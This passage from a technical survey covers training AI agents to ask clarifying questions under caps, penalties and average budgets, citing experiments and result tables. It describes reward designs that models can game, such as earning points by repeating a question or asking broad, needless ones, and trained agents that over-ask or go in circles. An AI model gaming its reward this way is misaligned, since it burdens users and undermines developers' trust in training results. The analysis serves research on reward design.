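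Mukherjee and colleagues also tried conversations of four, six, eight and ten turns on one dataset and report that ratings fell as conversations grew longer. Their standard errors imply that each test had about 15 problems, so a single problem could change accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

### Eight models with one to three questions

The most detailed evidence on caps comes from models that had already been trained. Without training them further, Zhang and colleagues stated a question limit in each agent's instructions and refused any optional question beyond it. They tested eight models three times on each of 382 tasks: 91 in retail, 40 for an airline, 91 in telephone support and 160 in online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the user, starting with a general goal and giving details only when the agent asked for them.

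The table shows results averaged over the eight models and four domains. Attention cost adds a penalty for each message that asks the user something, with extra penalties if the message is hard to read or avoidable.

| Limit | Messages asking something | Attention cost saved | Task reward (0–100) | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
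| Three | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Two | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| One | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| No questions allowed | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

Agents that asked nothing still kept 72% of the reward, so the 86% to 94% figures make the limits look better than they are. The share of the gain from asking is a fairer measure, and a limit of one question lost about half of that gain. However, the questions that a limit of three prevented had earned only about half as much reward per unit of attention as the average question.

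The caps also changed the kinds of questions agents asked. Without a cap, agents used 76% of their charged messages to ask for clarification and the rest to ask the user to confirm something or respond to a suggestion. With a cap of one, they used 94% to ask for clarification. The average rating for question value rose from 63.5 out of 100 without a cap to 69.4 across the three caps.

The best limit depended heavily on the domain:

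| Domain | Gain from asking without a limit (points) | Gain kept with one, two and three questions | Attention cost saved with one, two and three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 21.5 | 35%, 56%, 76% | 79%, 59%, 43% |
| Airline | 10.5 | 20%, 55%, 65% | 81%, 63%, 46% |
| Telephone support | 7.6 | 34%, 71%, 76% | 71%, 47%, 31% |
| Online shopping | 16.4 | 93%, 101%, 96% | 33%, 5%, −10% |

One question was nearly enough in online shopping, where agents without a limit asked only 1.28 times on average and could request several product features in one message. In retail, limiting agents to one question removed almost two thirds of the gain. The airline figures are much less certain because there were only 40 tasks. The 95% interval for the share of the gain kept with one question runs from −23% to 45%.

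The cap also affected models differently. With a limit of three questions, GPT-6 Astra's reward barely changed, from 74.4 to 74.3, while Grok 4.3's fell from 57.0 to 49.2. Llama 3.3's small gain from asking fell from 4.1 points to 1.5, while its attention cost fell only from 1.82 units to 1.49.

Caps were less successful on research tasks, where the simulated user had between 2 and 20 hidden clues and revealed one per question. Zhang and colleagues tested five models with limits of one to eight questions. On average, the limits reduced the attention cost by only 15.6% and lowered the reward from 32.7 to 29.6.

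### Other ways to reduce questions

Zhang and colleagues compared the caps with an instruction to ask sparingly and with a value-of-information gate, which estimates whether each question is worth asking. They also added a review of each question to the capped agents. These are the customer-service results, with the two capped methods averaged over limits of one to three:

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost (units) | Messages asking something |
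|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.4 | 2.84 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 3.7 | 2.43 |
| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 4.6 | 2.91 |
| Cap | 44.7 | 2.1 | 1.39 |
| Cap with memory-guided review | 43.9 | 1.8 | 1.24 |

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%. Their questions were no more efficient, since the reward per unit of attention stayed about the same.

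The value-of-information gate has the model list up to five things the user might mean and propose up to four questions. The model asks the best question if it expects the reply to raise the probability of the likeliest meaning by more than 0.27. The gate didn't reduce the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues examined its decisions on three GPT models and found a median estimated increase of 0.45, well above the threshold. Among approved questions, the estimates didn't correlate with the ratings for question value.

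A stricter gate reduced questions but earned less reward than a cap. With the threshold at 0.50 and every rejection enforced, the three models asked 1.73 times per conversation instead of 3.40. They earned 4.2 points less reward than capped agents at the same attention cost. Adding the original threshold to a cap barely changed the number of questions and lowered the reward by 4.5 points.

One likely reason is that the gate assigns value to certainty about what the user means, a weakness that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR to avoid. The comparison covers only Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of the gate, so it doesn't show that every method based on the value of information would do worse than a cap.

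Within the cap, memory-guided review uses a second call to the same model to check each optional question against a memory of the conversation before the question reaches the user. The reviewer can approve the question, replace it with a clearer or more useful one, or block it if the user has already answered it or a tool can find the answer. The memory contains the user's replies word for word, a summary that the model can revise, and links to the evidence behind each entry. The review adds about 1.8 model calls and eight seconds to each conversation.

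Under the same caps, the review removed 20% of the questions rated 4 or below for value and 5% of those rated 8 or above. Without the memory, it removed good and bad questions at about the same rate, and the reward was 0.7 points lower than with a plain cap that used the same amount of attention. In telephone support, GPT-6 Astra's rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% when the reviewer had no memory, 18% when it could read more of the recent conversation, and 1% when it had the full memory.

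The improvement in question value depends partly on which model rates it. On a sample of questions, the increase was 3.5 points out of 100 with the main rating model and 0.7 with Grok 4.6. The latter was too small to distinguish from zero, although Grok 4.6's ratings agreed less often with those of human annotators.

In online shopping, the review had mistaken product options for the shopper's preferences. Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter rule that let the review block a question only for a specific reason, such as an earlier answer from the user. On three GPT models, the share of questions blocked fell from 29% to 10%, and the reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2. The researchers devised the rule after studying failures on the test tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks. In retail development tasks, the same rule appeared to lower the reward by 9.4 points, though the interval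 was wide (−19.6 to +0.7).

### Choosing a cap for training

These experiments can suggest a cap for training but can't predict its effect, because a model in training can adapt to the limit. It could learn to ask its most useful question first, which would reduce the loss of reward. If the cap counts messages instead of separate questions, the model could also learn to put several questions in one message.

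Before training, a developer can test the untrained model with no questions allowed, with each candidate cap, and with no cap, then compare how much of the benefit of asking questions remains under each cap. On Zhang and colleagues' tasks, this would suggest a cap of one message for online shopping and at least three for retail. Each kind of task should be compared separately, since the average over all four domains would hide this difference.

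A cap that is too low can also teach the model not to ask at all. On the flight request, a cap of one leaves only the first question's gain of 0.05, so any penalty above 0.05 makes guessing the better choice. In telephone support, GPT-6 Astra gained 12.8 points when its limit rose from one question to two, and another 5.9 when it rose to three. Training under a cap of one would never have exposed the model to those gains. When the right number is unclear, it is probably safer to set the cap slightly too high during training and use the penalty to discourage unnecessary questions.

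## Holding the average number of questions to a budget

Suppose a company promises its customers an average of at most one question for every two requests. A hard cap can't guarantee this average, and a fixed penalty achieves it only if the developer happens to choose the right size. In constrained training, the developer sets the permitted average and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during the run, raising it while the model's average is above the limit and lowering it while the average is below.

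### The objective and the multiplier

Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process describes an agent that makes a series of choices, each of which affects its reward and the situation it faces next. The constrained version adds a limit on some average cost. For clarifying questions, the aim is to

maximise the average of S, with the average of n no higher than B

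where B is the average question budget, and S and n are the task score and the number of questions, as before. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty:

average of S − λ × (average of n − B)

The number λ is the multiplier, and it is never negative. The model can't affect λ × B, so in effect it trains on S − λ × n, the familiar penalised reward with λ in place of α. After each batch of conversations, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

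new λ = old λ + η × (mean questions in the batch − B)

Here η is a step size. If the result is below zero, λ becomes zero, and the developer can also set a maximum.

Rajput and Vogelstein use a step size of 0.1. With a budget of 0.5 and a mean of 0.95 questions, λ rises by 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 after the batch. In an invented run that starts with λ at zero, the multiplier might develop like this:

| Batches | Mean questions | Change in λ per batch | λ at the end |
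|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.95 | +0.045 | 0.45 |
| 11–20 | 0.70 | +0.020 | 0.65 |
| 21–30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 31–40 | 0.40 | −0.010 | 0.55 |

When the model reaches the budget, the multiplier λ stops changing but keeps its value, so questions are still penalized. λ can also settle at zero if the model asks fewer questions than the budget allows even without a penalty. Researchers call such a budget slack, and training then proceeds as if there were no limit.

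The step size determines how quickly the penalty λ responds. Rajput and Vogelstein's untrained model exceeded a budget of 0.5 by about 0.36 questions. At that rate, λ would need 28 batches to reach 1, and their runs lasted only 80. A larger step would make λ react faster but also respond more to chance. With 32 conversations in a batch, the mean number of questions has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so a model exactly on budget will often appear above or below it.

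### How a budget divides questions among requests

Suppose that, among ten equally common requests, one question would raise the score by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 points on five of them and by nothing on the rest. Under a budget of 0.3 questions per request, the best policy asks about the three requests with the largest gains, and any penalty λ between 20 and 30 points leads to this policy. To choose a fixed penalty in this range, the developer would have to know the gains in advance.

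An average budget can also produce results that no fixed penalty can. In the earlier example of a task that needs two details, the model scored 50 with no questions, 54 with one and 70 with two, and no penalty made asking once the best choice. Under an average budget of one, the model can ask both questions in half of its conversations and none in the other half. It then scores 60 on average, compared with 54 if it asks once every time. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) note in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* that solutions to constrained problems take this form, a mixture of two fixed policies.

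On identical requests, the model can follow such a mixture only by choosing at random, and developers often turn off randomness when they test or release a model. A model with a 60% chance of asking one question on every request would average 0.6 questions in training, but it would ask every time if it always took the more likely option. Rajput and Vogelstein sample the choice in training and take the more likely option in testing, so the average the multiplier controls is not quite the one they test. They compensate by using the test settings to choose among saved versions of the model.

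### Why the multiplier is not a price in task score

In the formulas above, λ has the same unit as α, points of task score per question. Rajput and Vogelstein's algorithm changes the unit. It is a version of PPO that computes one set of advantages for the task score and another for the number of questions. It rescales each set across the batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then combines them:

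advantage = normalised task advantage − λ × normalised question advantage

At λ = 1, a typical difference in questions counts as much as a typical difference in task score, however large either of them is. The implied price of a question is

λ × (spread of task advantages ÷ spread of question advantages)

Suppose the task advantages have a spread of 30 points and the question advantages a spread of 0.6 questions. A multiplier of λ = 0.4 then penalizes each question by 20 points. If the number of questions the model asks later becomes more uniform and its spread falls to 0.2, the same λ penalizes each question by 60 points.

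The algorithm then normalises the combined advantage again. If the two parts are uncorrelated, this divides both by √(1 + λ²). At λ = 1, each part has a weight of 0.71. At λ = 10, the maximum that Rajput and Vogelstein allow, questions have a weight of nearly 1 and the task score only 0.1. Raising λ therefore shifts weight from the task score to the question count without increasing the overall strength of training. If the model can't reach its budget, λ keeps rising, and whether the code works could end up having almost no effect on training.

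The budget can still hold, because the update to λ depends only on how many questions the model asks. If the effective penalty is too low, the average number of questions stays above the budget and λ rises until the penalty is large enough. A fixed α under GDPO doesn't adjust this way. But the developer can't interpret the final λ as the value of a question, or reuse it as a fixed penalty in another run.

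Other implementations keep the penalty multiplier in units of success. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to stay within limits on steps, tokens and tool calls. Its multiplier keeps this unit because it uses Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. One version caps the multiplier at 1, so that a successful attempt that breaks the limit never scores below a failed attempt that stays within it.

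### A coding model under seven budgets

Rajput and Vogelstein trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model, by updating about 40 million added weights and leaving its original 7 billion unchanged. Their benchmark, HumanEvalComm, contains standard programming exercises whose instructions have been made ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete, or a combination of these. They used 303 defective tasks for training, 52 for validation and 417 for testing. They kept all versions of an exercise in the same set so that the model could not learn a test task's missing details during training.

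On each turn the model either asks or submits code. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the complete instructions, answers only what the model asks, and reports how many separate pieces of information the model requested in each message. Submitted code runs against hidden tests, and its score is the share it passes. Rajput and Vogelstein call this score pass@1, which usually means the share of tasks solved completely.

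A conversation that reached six turns without code scored zero. The training also had a budget of four turns on average, but no batch averaged more than 3.33, so the multiplier for turns stayed at zero. Each run covered 80 batches of 32 conversations, or 2,560, far fewer than the 700,000 in a single round of Berant and colleagues' training on Pacific.

They trained ten models at seven budgets, with two runs at each of three budgets:

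| Average budget | Runs | Mean questions in testing | Score (0–100) | Multiplier in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.856 | 69.0 | – |
| 0 | 1 | Above budget | Below 69.0 | Could not bring the model within budget |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.417 | Below 69.0 | Could not hold the budget in testing |
| 0.5 | 2 | About 0.45 | 68.3 and 71.9 | Persistently positive |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.782 and 0.719 | 76.1 and 74.8 | Persistently positive |
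| 1.0 | 2 | 0.859 and 1.072 | 77.8 and 76.4 | Positive at times |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 1 each | Budget slack | No further gain | About zero |

The multiplier changed how often the models asked questions. At a budget of 0.5, the average number of questions fell to about half the untrained model's. The models trained at 0.5 and 0.75 also asked more questions about tasks with several defects than about tasks with one, although training included no difficulty labels.

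The two tightest budgets failed. With a budget of zero, the model was still asking questions after 80 batches and scored below the untrained model. With a budget of 0.25, it averaged exactly 0.25 questions on the validation tasks but 0.417 on the test tasks. Since training improved the models at looser budgets, the poor scores probably came from discouraging questions about details the model could learn only by asking.

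Part of the overshoot at 0.25 could come from how Rajput and Vogelstein selected the final models. From the versions saved during a run, they took the one with the highest validation score among those within budget. An average over 52 tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.08 questions, so this method favours versions that happened to ask little on those tasks. Using a larger validation set or selecting versions some distance below the budget would reduce the problem.

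They also count the run that averaged 0.782 as within its budget of 0.75, because the excess is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). That test shows only that the data are consistent with compliance. The 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.84, so the true average could also be well above the budget. A developer who has promised users an average should require the upper end of the interval to be below that average.

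### What the budget contributed

The models with slack budgets also beat the untrained model, so Rajput and Vogelstein treat those runs as an approximate control and accept that PPO accounts for part of the gain. Accuracy was at least as high at the slack budgets as at 0.75, so although the constraint reduced the number of questions, the experiment gives no evidence that it raised accuracy.

How much that reduction lowers the score depends on the baseline. Compared with the models trained at a budget of 1.0, the 0.5 models asked about half as many questions and scored 7 points lower on average. Rajput and Vogelstein instead compare the 0.5 models with the untrained one, find no significant difference in score, and conclude that training can halve the question rate without loss, but the untrained model hadn't had the benefit of PPO.

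The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how much each extra question raises the task score, which the multiplier doesn't provide. The average score rose by about 18 points for each extra question per conversation between the 0.5 and 0.75 models, and by about 8 between the 0.75 and 1.0 models. These estimates are very uncertain, since two runs at the same budget differed by up to 3.6 points.

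Two published conversations suggest that the improvement came from learning what form the answer should take. In one, the task is to compute the area of a triangle, but the instructions are cut off, leaving the phrase "length of a side and high". The untrained model asked whether "high" meant height, was told that it did, and submitted the bare formula instead of a function, which failed every test. A model trained at 0.5 asked nothing and submitted a complete function with the same formula.

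In the other conversation, the instructions mention only a sum of squared numbers. The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list. A model trained at a budget of 1.0 asked a better question, what the task was, and learned that it had to round each number up before squaring it.

The test scores suggest that both kinds of learning occurred. At a budget of 1.0, the score rose from 73.7 to 81.1 in conversations without a question, and from 67.8 to 77.4 in conversations with one. But each model decided when to ask, so each group contains different tasks before and after training. As a cleaner test, Rajput and Vogelstein suggest freezing the model's code-writing and training only its questions.

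### How training reaches the decision to ask

A budget has to change how often the model asks questions, but Rajput and Vogelstein's training never adjusts the choice to ask directly. Each of the model's messages begins with a marker for either a question or code. The program compares the model's scores for the two markers and selects one, and the model writes the rest. The PPO update covers only the text after the marker. A higher λ makes the wording of questions less likely. The same weights also produce the marker scores, so the choice to ask shifts as a side effect.

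Rajput and Vogelstein designed it this way so that training would not attribute the result of an entire conversation to a single word. But discouraging one question may make a different question more likely, which might be one reason the model with a budget of zero kept asking. The step size could be another, because at the untrained model's rate λ would rise by only 0.09 per batch. They don't compare their method with one that trains the choice directly, so the effect of this design is unknown.

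Because HumanEvalComm contains no clear tasks, an average of 0.75 means 0.75 questions per defective task. Suppose a developer releases that model to users whose requests are ambiguous one time in five. It will average 0.15 questions per request if it asks nothing about the clear ones, and 0.75 if it asks about them as often as about the ambiguous ones. The experiment doesn't show which figure would be closer to the model's actual average.

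On tasks whose only defect was ambiguity, every model scored near the maximum whether or not it asked questions, so there was little reason to ask. Rajput and Vogelstein also report that the trained models learned to skip questions on the easier incomplete tasks, while the untrained model seemed to do so at random.

A developer who can label the training requests as clear or ambiguous could include both kinds and give each its own budget and multiplier, such as a budget of 0.05 questions per clear request and 1.0 per ambiguous one. Lamb and colleagues similarly keep a separate multiplier for each of their limits, because an agent under a single pooled constraint could break the tight limits and make up for it on the generous ones.

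### The claimed saving in tuning

Rajput and Vogelstein present constrained training as a way to avoid tuning a separate penalty for every budget. They write that it "naturally accommodates arbitrary budgets within a single training run", but their own experiment used at least one run for each budget. Carrara and colleagues had described this limitation in 2019, noting that in a CMDP the developer must fix the budget before training and can't change it afterwards.

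Constrained training might still reach a chosen average number of questions in one run, where a fixed penalty would take several. Rajput and Vogelstein report no models trained with fixed penalties on the same tasks, which they would have needed to test this. Ten runs at different fixed penalties would also have produced ten points on a trade-off curve, from which a developer could estimate the penalty for any average in between.

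The constrained runs didn't always reach their targets either. Of the six runs with budgets below 1.0, the two with the tightest budgets missed them, and one of the two runs at 1.0 significantly exceeded its budget. In the method's favour, all ten runs used the same step size and other settings, so the runs at 0.5 and 0.75 needed no tuning for those budgets.

Lamb and colleagues compare learned and fixed penalties, though for steps, tokens and tool calls instead of questions. They trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 on tasks in simulated phone apps and in a grid world, and measured how often each model succeeded within its limit. The table shows how far some methods fell short of the best one at each limit, averaged over eight experiments.

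| Treatment of costs in training | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Learned penalty for exceeding the limit, plus a fixed one that grows with the excess | 2.92 |
| No reward for any attempt over the limit | 3.33 |
| Fixed penalty per unit from the first unit onwards | 3.75 |
| Reward of −1 for any attempt over the limit | 6.00 |
| Learned penalty for exceeding the limit, alone | 7.46 |
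| Attempt stopped at the limit | 7.56 |

The learned penalty worked best when combined with a fixed one and did poorly by itself. The fixed penalty per unit, which most resembles an ordinary question penalty, beat the learned penalty alone by almost four points. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run per method, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

The learned penalty in that comparison was the same for every attempt over the limit, however large the excess. When all the attempts in a group exceeded the limit, the penalty cancelled out, and if all of them also failed, the model learned nothing from the group. A multiplier on the number of questions largely avoids this problem because it penalizes an attempt with five questions more than one with two. Lamb and colleagues' results therefore don't show that Rajput and Vogelstein would have done better with a fixed α,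 but they also give no reason to assume that a learned multiplier is better.

### Budgets in earlier dialogue research

Early systems that learned when to ask used a fixed penalty for each question. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), for example, trained a simulated student to decide whether to ask its teacher a question before answering, and allowed it to ask at most once.

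Rajput and Vogelstein cite two later dialogue studies as examples of CMDPs. In *Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the budget is the number of interactions with real people available for training a system that books cinema tickets, between 50 and 300 in the experiments. The method determines when to use these interactions and when to rely on simulated users. It doesn't limit the average number of questions per conversation, though a fixed penalty of 1 per turn, against a reward of 80 for success, encourages short dialogues. In *Learning to Ask Efficiently in Dialogue* (2025), Waki, Takeda and Komatani apply reinforcement learning to active learning, where a system selects what to ask about to learn.

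Carrara and colleagues' work is a closer precedent. They simulated a telephone system that needs several details from a caller, such as the area, price range and type of food for a restaurant booking. The system can ask the caller to say a detail, which it may mishear, or to enter it on the keypad, which is accurate but tedious. The caller may hang up. The system earns a reward for getting every detail right, and the budget limits how often callers are expected to hang up rather than how many questions the system asks.

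They also avoided needing a new training run for each budget by making the budget an input to the policy. One such model performed almost as well as a set of policies that took ten training runs at fixed penalties, and its results varied less from run to run. It stayed within every budget in the telephone task but exceeded a budget of zero in a driving simulation. This is the best evidence in dialogue research that budgets can reduce the number of training runs, but the reduction came from making the budget an input, which Rajput and Vogelstein don't do.

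### One model for many budgets

Lamb and colleagues do the same with language models. They draw a limit at random for each training task and state the limit and the remaining allowance in the text the agent reads at every turn. They trained on six limits per resource, and in the phone-app tasks the better methods also worked at limits between those six. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) likewise gives a search agent its search limit and the number of searches left. Applied to clarifying questions, this approach would resemble Berant and colleagues' steerable policy, but with a question budget in the prompt instead of a penalty per question.

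These limits apply to single tasks, so they are closer to caps than to averages. Lamb and colleagues' learned penalty then controls how often the agent exceeds its limit:

new λ = old λ + η × (share of attempts over the limit − permitted share)

A similar rule could protect the users who get the most questions, which a budget for the average doesn't do. If the developer allows at most 5% of conversations to contain more than two questions, and 10% currently do, a step size of 0.1 raises λ by 0.005 after each batch.

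Limits on steps also encourage bundling. Under a limit of ten steps, Lamb and colleagues' trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with about one for an agent trained only on task success. The prompt advised all of these agents to combine calls.

None of the methods kept every attempt within its limit. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a product with a strict limit still needs a cutoff.

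## When the penalty is too weak: needless and repeated questions

A model may ask too many questions because there is no penalty for asking, so it keeps going as long as each question helps a little. It may also do so because the reward includes a bonus for each question, for its quality or for the information it brings out. In the first case, a small penalty is enough to stop questions that barely help. In the second, the penalty must be larger than the bonus.

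Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time if it answers at once, 90% after one question and 92% after two, and further questions don't help. With a success worth 1, its expected rewards are:

| Questions | No bonus or penalty | Penalty of 0.05 | Bonus of 0.10, penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
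| 10 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 1.42 |

With no penalty, a second question is still worth asking because it raises the chance of a correct answer by two percentage points. Further questions don't change the reward, so whether the model stops depends on chance and habit. A penalty of 0.05 per question makes one question the best choice. If the developer also adds a bonus of 0.10 per question, every question after the second earns another 0.05 without improving the answer. A conversation with 21 questions and a wrong answer would then earn 1.05, more than a correct answer given at once. To make one question the best choice again, the developer would have to raise the penalty above 0.12, which is the bonus plus the second question's gain of 0.02.

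A model may also ask needless questions before any training. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests models on requests that may refer to more than one thing. The untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.2% it reached when it never asked. A developer who doesn't measure these rates before training could blame the penalty for behavior the model already had.

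### Training with and without a charge for bad questions

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares agents trained with and without a reward for good questioning. The researchers trained an open model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, to find the functions in a software project that need changing and to answer research questions by searching documents. They used a language model to make the requests vague, which cut the software problem reports from an average of 194 words to 11. The simulated user still had the full requests.

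Their reward, PPP (productivity, proactivity and personalization), adds together a task score, a score for the agent's questions and a score for following the user's preferences. The simulated user sorts each question by the effort it takes to answer:

| Effort | What the agent asks for | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Something stated in the full request | No charge, and +0.05 once if every question in the conversation is low-effort |
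| Medium | Something the user doesn't know and declines to answer | −0.1 per question |
| High | Something the user would have to look up or work out, such as by reading the code | −0.5 per question |

The bonus is the same for one good question as for five, so it doesn't pay the agent to ask more.

In preliminary runs, Sun and colleagues removed the charges and the bonus:

| Reward for questions | Questions per conversation | Good questions | Share that were good |
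|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Charges only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Charges and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed about 96% of the bad questions, but also 70% of the good ones, which weren't penalized. One likely reason is that the agent can't be sure in advance how the user will rate a question. If half its questions are bad, the average penalty per question is at least 0.05. The bonus brought back some of the good questions. Sun and colleagues give no task scores for these runs, so it's unclear whether the lost questions would have helped.

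The main experiment does include task scores. It compares the full reward with one that leaves out the score for questions and one that uses the task score alone:

| Measure (0–100) | Untrained | Full reward | No reward for questions | Task score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: task score | 38.6 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Software: low-effort conversations | 43.7 | 75.6 | 37.8 | 42.5 |
| Research: accuracy | 18.2 | 26.6 | 23.0 | 25.5 |
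| Research: low-effort conversations | 37.6 | 47.7 | 44.8 | 39.6 |

A conversation counts as low-effort only if every question in it is low-effort. It also fails the test if the agent guesses wrongly on a vague request without asking, so the measure covers asking too few questions as well as asking bad ones.

Sun and colleagues argue that an agent with no incentive to ask well sends many poor questions instead of addressing what is blocking it, which can hurt its work. Task scores were lower without the reward for questions, which fits this account. But on software tasks, the agent trained on the task score alone did just as well as the one trained with the full reward. The experiment therefore shows that the penalties improved the questions with little or no loss in task score, but not that they raised the score.

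With the full reward, the average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 during training, mostly because the model asked more low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions rose and then fell, while high-effort ones stayed rare. Without the reward for questions, the two undesirable kinds, medium- and high-effort, kept increasing. A rise in questions early in training therefore doesn't reliably indicate a weak penalty, because the model may still be learning which ones to ask. The trained agent asked about every vague software request, up from half before training, and still rarely asked about precise ones.

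The preference score complicates the comparison. One of the twelve kinds of simulated user in training wants at least three questions, and the reward deducts 1 for each missing question. Another wants none, and the reward deducts 1 if the agent asks anything. Some of the agent's questions therefore come from these preferences, which were still present in the version without the score for questions.

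The published training formula also raises any negative reward to zero before comparing an attempt with the group average. An attempt with a task score of 0.3 reaches zero after three medium-effort questions, so a fourth doesn't lower its reward. A complete failure stays at zero however many bad questions it contains. This could weaken the penalty when the agent is stuck and most likely to repeat itself. Some programmers who tried the agent complained that it repeated questions or went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail, but the study doesn't establish that the formula caused this.

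### Rewards for asking good questions

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) reward a model for the quality of each question it asks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,000 synthetic conversations about booking hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services. The model earns up to 1 point for using the required format and 1 point if a judging model rates its question as good. A poor question gets 0 points from the judge, the same as asking no question, even when none is needed.

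This reward doesn't limit the number of questions, yet the average number of turns per conversation fell from 8.1 to 5.8, while the success rate rose from 26% to 46%. One reason may be that training scored one turn at a time, so a second question couldn't add to the points for the first. The training data also marked the turns that needed clarification, which gave the model little practice at asking elsewhere. And a conversation ends when the booking succeeds, so a model that fails less often will usually take fewer turns.

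The number of turns doesn't show how many questions were unnecessary, and Acikgoz and colleagues don't report how often the model asks questions when a request is already clear. They acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalise excessive questions and could encourage long or repetitive ones in other settings. In their examples of the model's reasoning, it often wrongly concluded early in training that it had all the information it needed, but later wrote that it should confirm the user's travel plans and "ensure everything is clear to avoid any mix-ups". They present this as progress, but it gives some reason for concern, because a model that always reasoned this way would ask for confirmation even when it didn't need it.

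*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for asking questions that elicit hidden information. The model gathers information for a professional document, such as a plan for teaching mathematics to young children. It sees the goal and the basic facts, while the simulated user also has the recommended procedure and the required format. Each question earns 1 point if answering it would draw on at least one sentence hidden from the model. After up to five questions, GPT-4o writes the document, but the document's quality doesn't affect the reward.

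The model can stop early, but each successful question earns it another point, so only the limit of five questions restrains it. The published formula also checks every question against the whole hidden text, including sentences the user has already revealed, so the model could earn all 5 points by asking for the same detail five times.

Broad questions also score well because they need to relate to only one hidden sentence. For the mathematics plan, the trained model asked how to "create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to how engaged the pupils are, which is close to asking the teacher to do the work. Three annotators preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons with OpenAI's o3-mini, and o3-mini's in 20%. However, they judged how inspiring each question would be in a brainstorming session, not how much work it would take to answer.

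The trained model's questions led to better documents, which met 65% of the requirements, against 50% with the untrained model. The trained model's results peaked at five questions, while GPT-4o's stopped improving after three. Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-asking, and every task had hidden information, so we can't tell from the experiment what the model would do with a complete request.

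*When and What to Ask* measures needless questions. Its reward gives credit for questions about items on a list of missing information, and the training program compares each question with the full list, including items the user has already supplied. Under the published formula, asking again about a supplied detail therefore still receives at least 0.8, while answering before the last turn receives a penalty of 2.

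The model asked more needless questions after training. One version was trained on requests with missing details, and the other on requests containing false claims that it had to identify and correct.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless question, requests with missing details | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| Needless question, requests with false claims | 0.8% | 21.0% | 46.3% |
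| Needless question, underspecified mathematics problems | 0.5% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Clear tasks answered without a question | 100% | 62.5% | 50% |

The first three rows give the share of conversations in which the model asked at least one question after resolving every item on the list. Each conversation had three turns, and the model had to answer on the last, so it could ask only two questions. A longer limit could have produced more needless questions. Both trained versions correctly answered about 62% of requests with missing details, so the version that asked needless questions in nearly five times as many conversations gained almost no accuracy from them.

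The figures for clear tasks are less certain. Every published share is a multiple of one eighth, so the test probably contained only about eight such tasks. *When and What to Ask* treats direct answers and redundant questions as secondary to accuracy, and suggests developers could tune the model's tendency to ask. It reports no runs with other reward values, so it doesn't show how much a larger deduction would help.

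COLLABLLM also became less likely to answer clear requests directly, because its token penalty did not offset whatever in training encouraged questions.

### Rewarding questions that matter to the task

*Asking What Matters* rewards a set of questions for its overall quality, without adding points for each question. The trained model, CLARITI, reads a software problem report and can ask several questions in one message. A separate coding agent then uses the answers to attempt the repair.

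To find out which information matters, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed details from real problem reports and ran the coding agent on 700 of the resulting versions. They used Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among several contributors, to estimate how strongly each kind of information was associated with success. Error messages and descriptions of the failure ranked highest, although the uncertainty ranges for the different kinds overlapped.

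The reward is the average of four scores: the share of questions that aren't redundant, the share that aren't generic or similar to others, the share that the user can answer, and the average importance of the information requested. A question counts as answerable if its answer is in the full report but not in the shortened one. If a set of questions falls below the minimum on any score, the reward is zero and the later scores aren't checked.

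Because these are shares and averages, a fourth question doesn't automatically earn extra points, and it lowers the average if it asks about something less important than the first three. But there is no penalty for asking it, and the number of questions still rose from 1.5 before reinforcement learning to 3.0 after it. The minimum standards may have contributed, because adding acceptable questions to a set that contains a redundant one can keep the whole set from scoring zero.

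On 250 shortened problem reports, the results were:

| Source of questions | Problems solved | Questions | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
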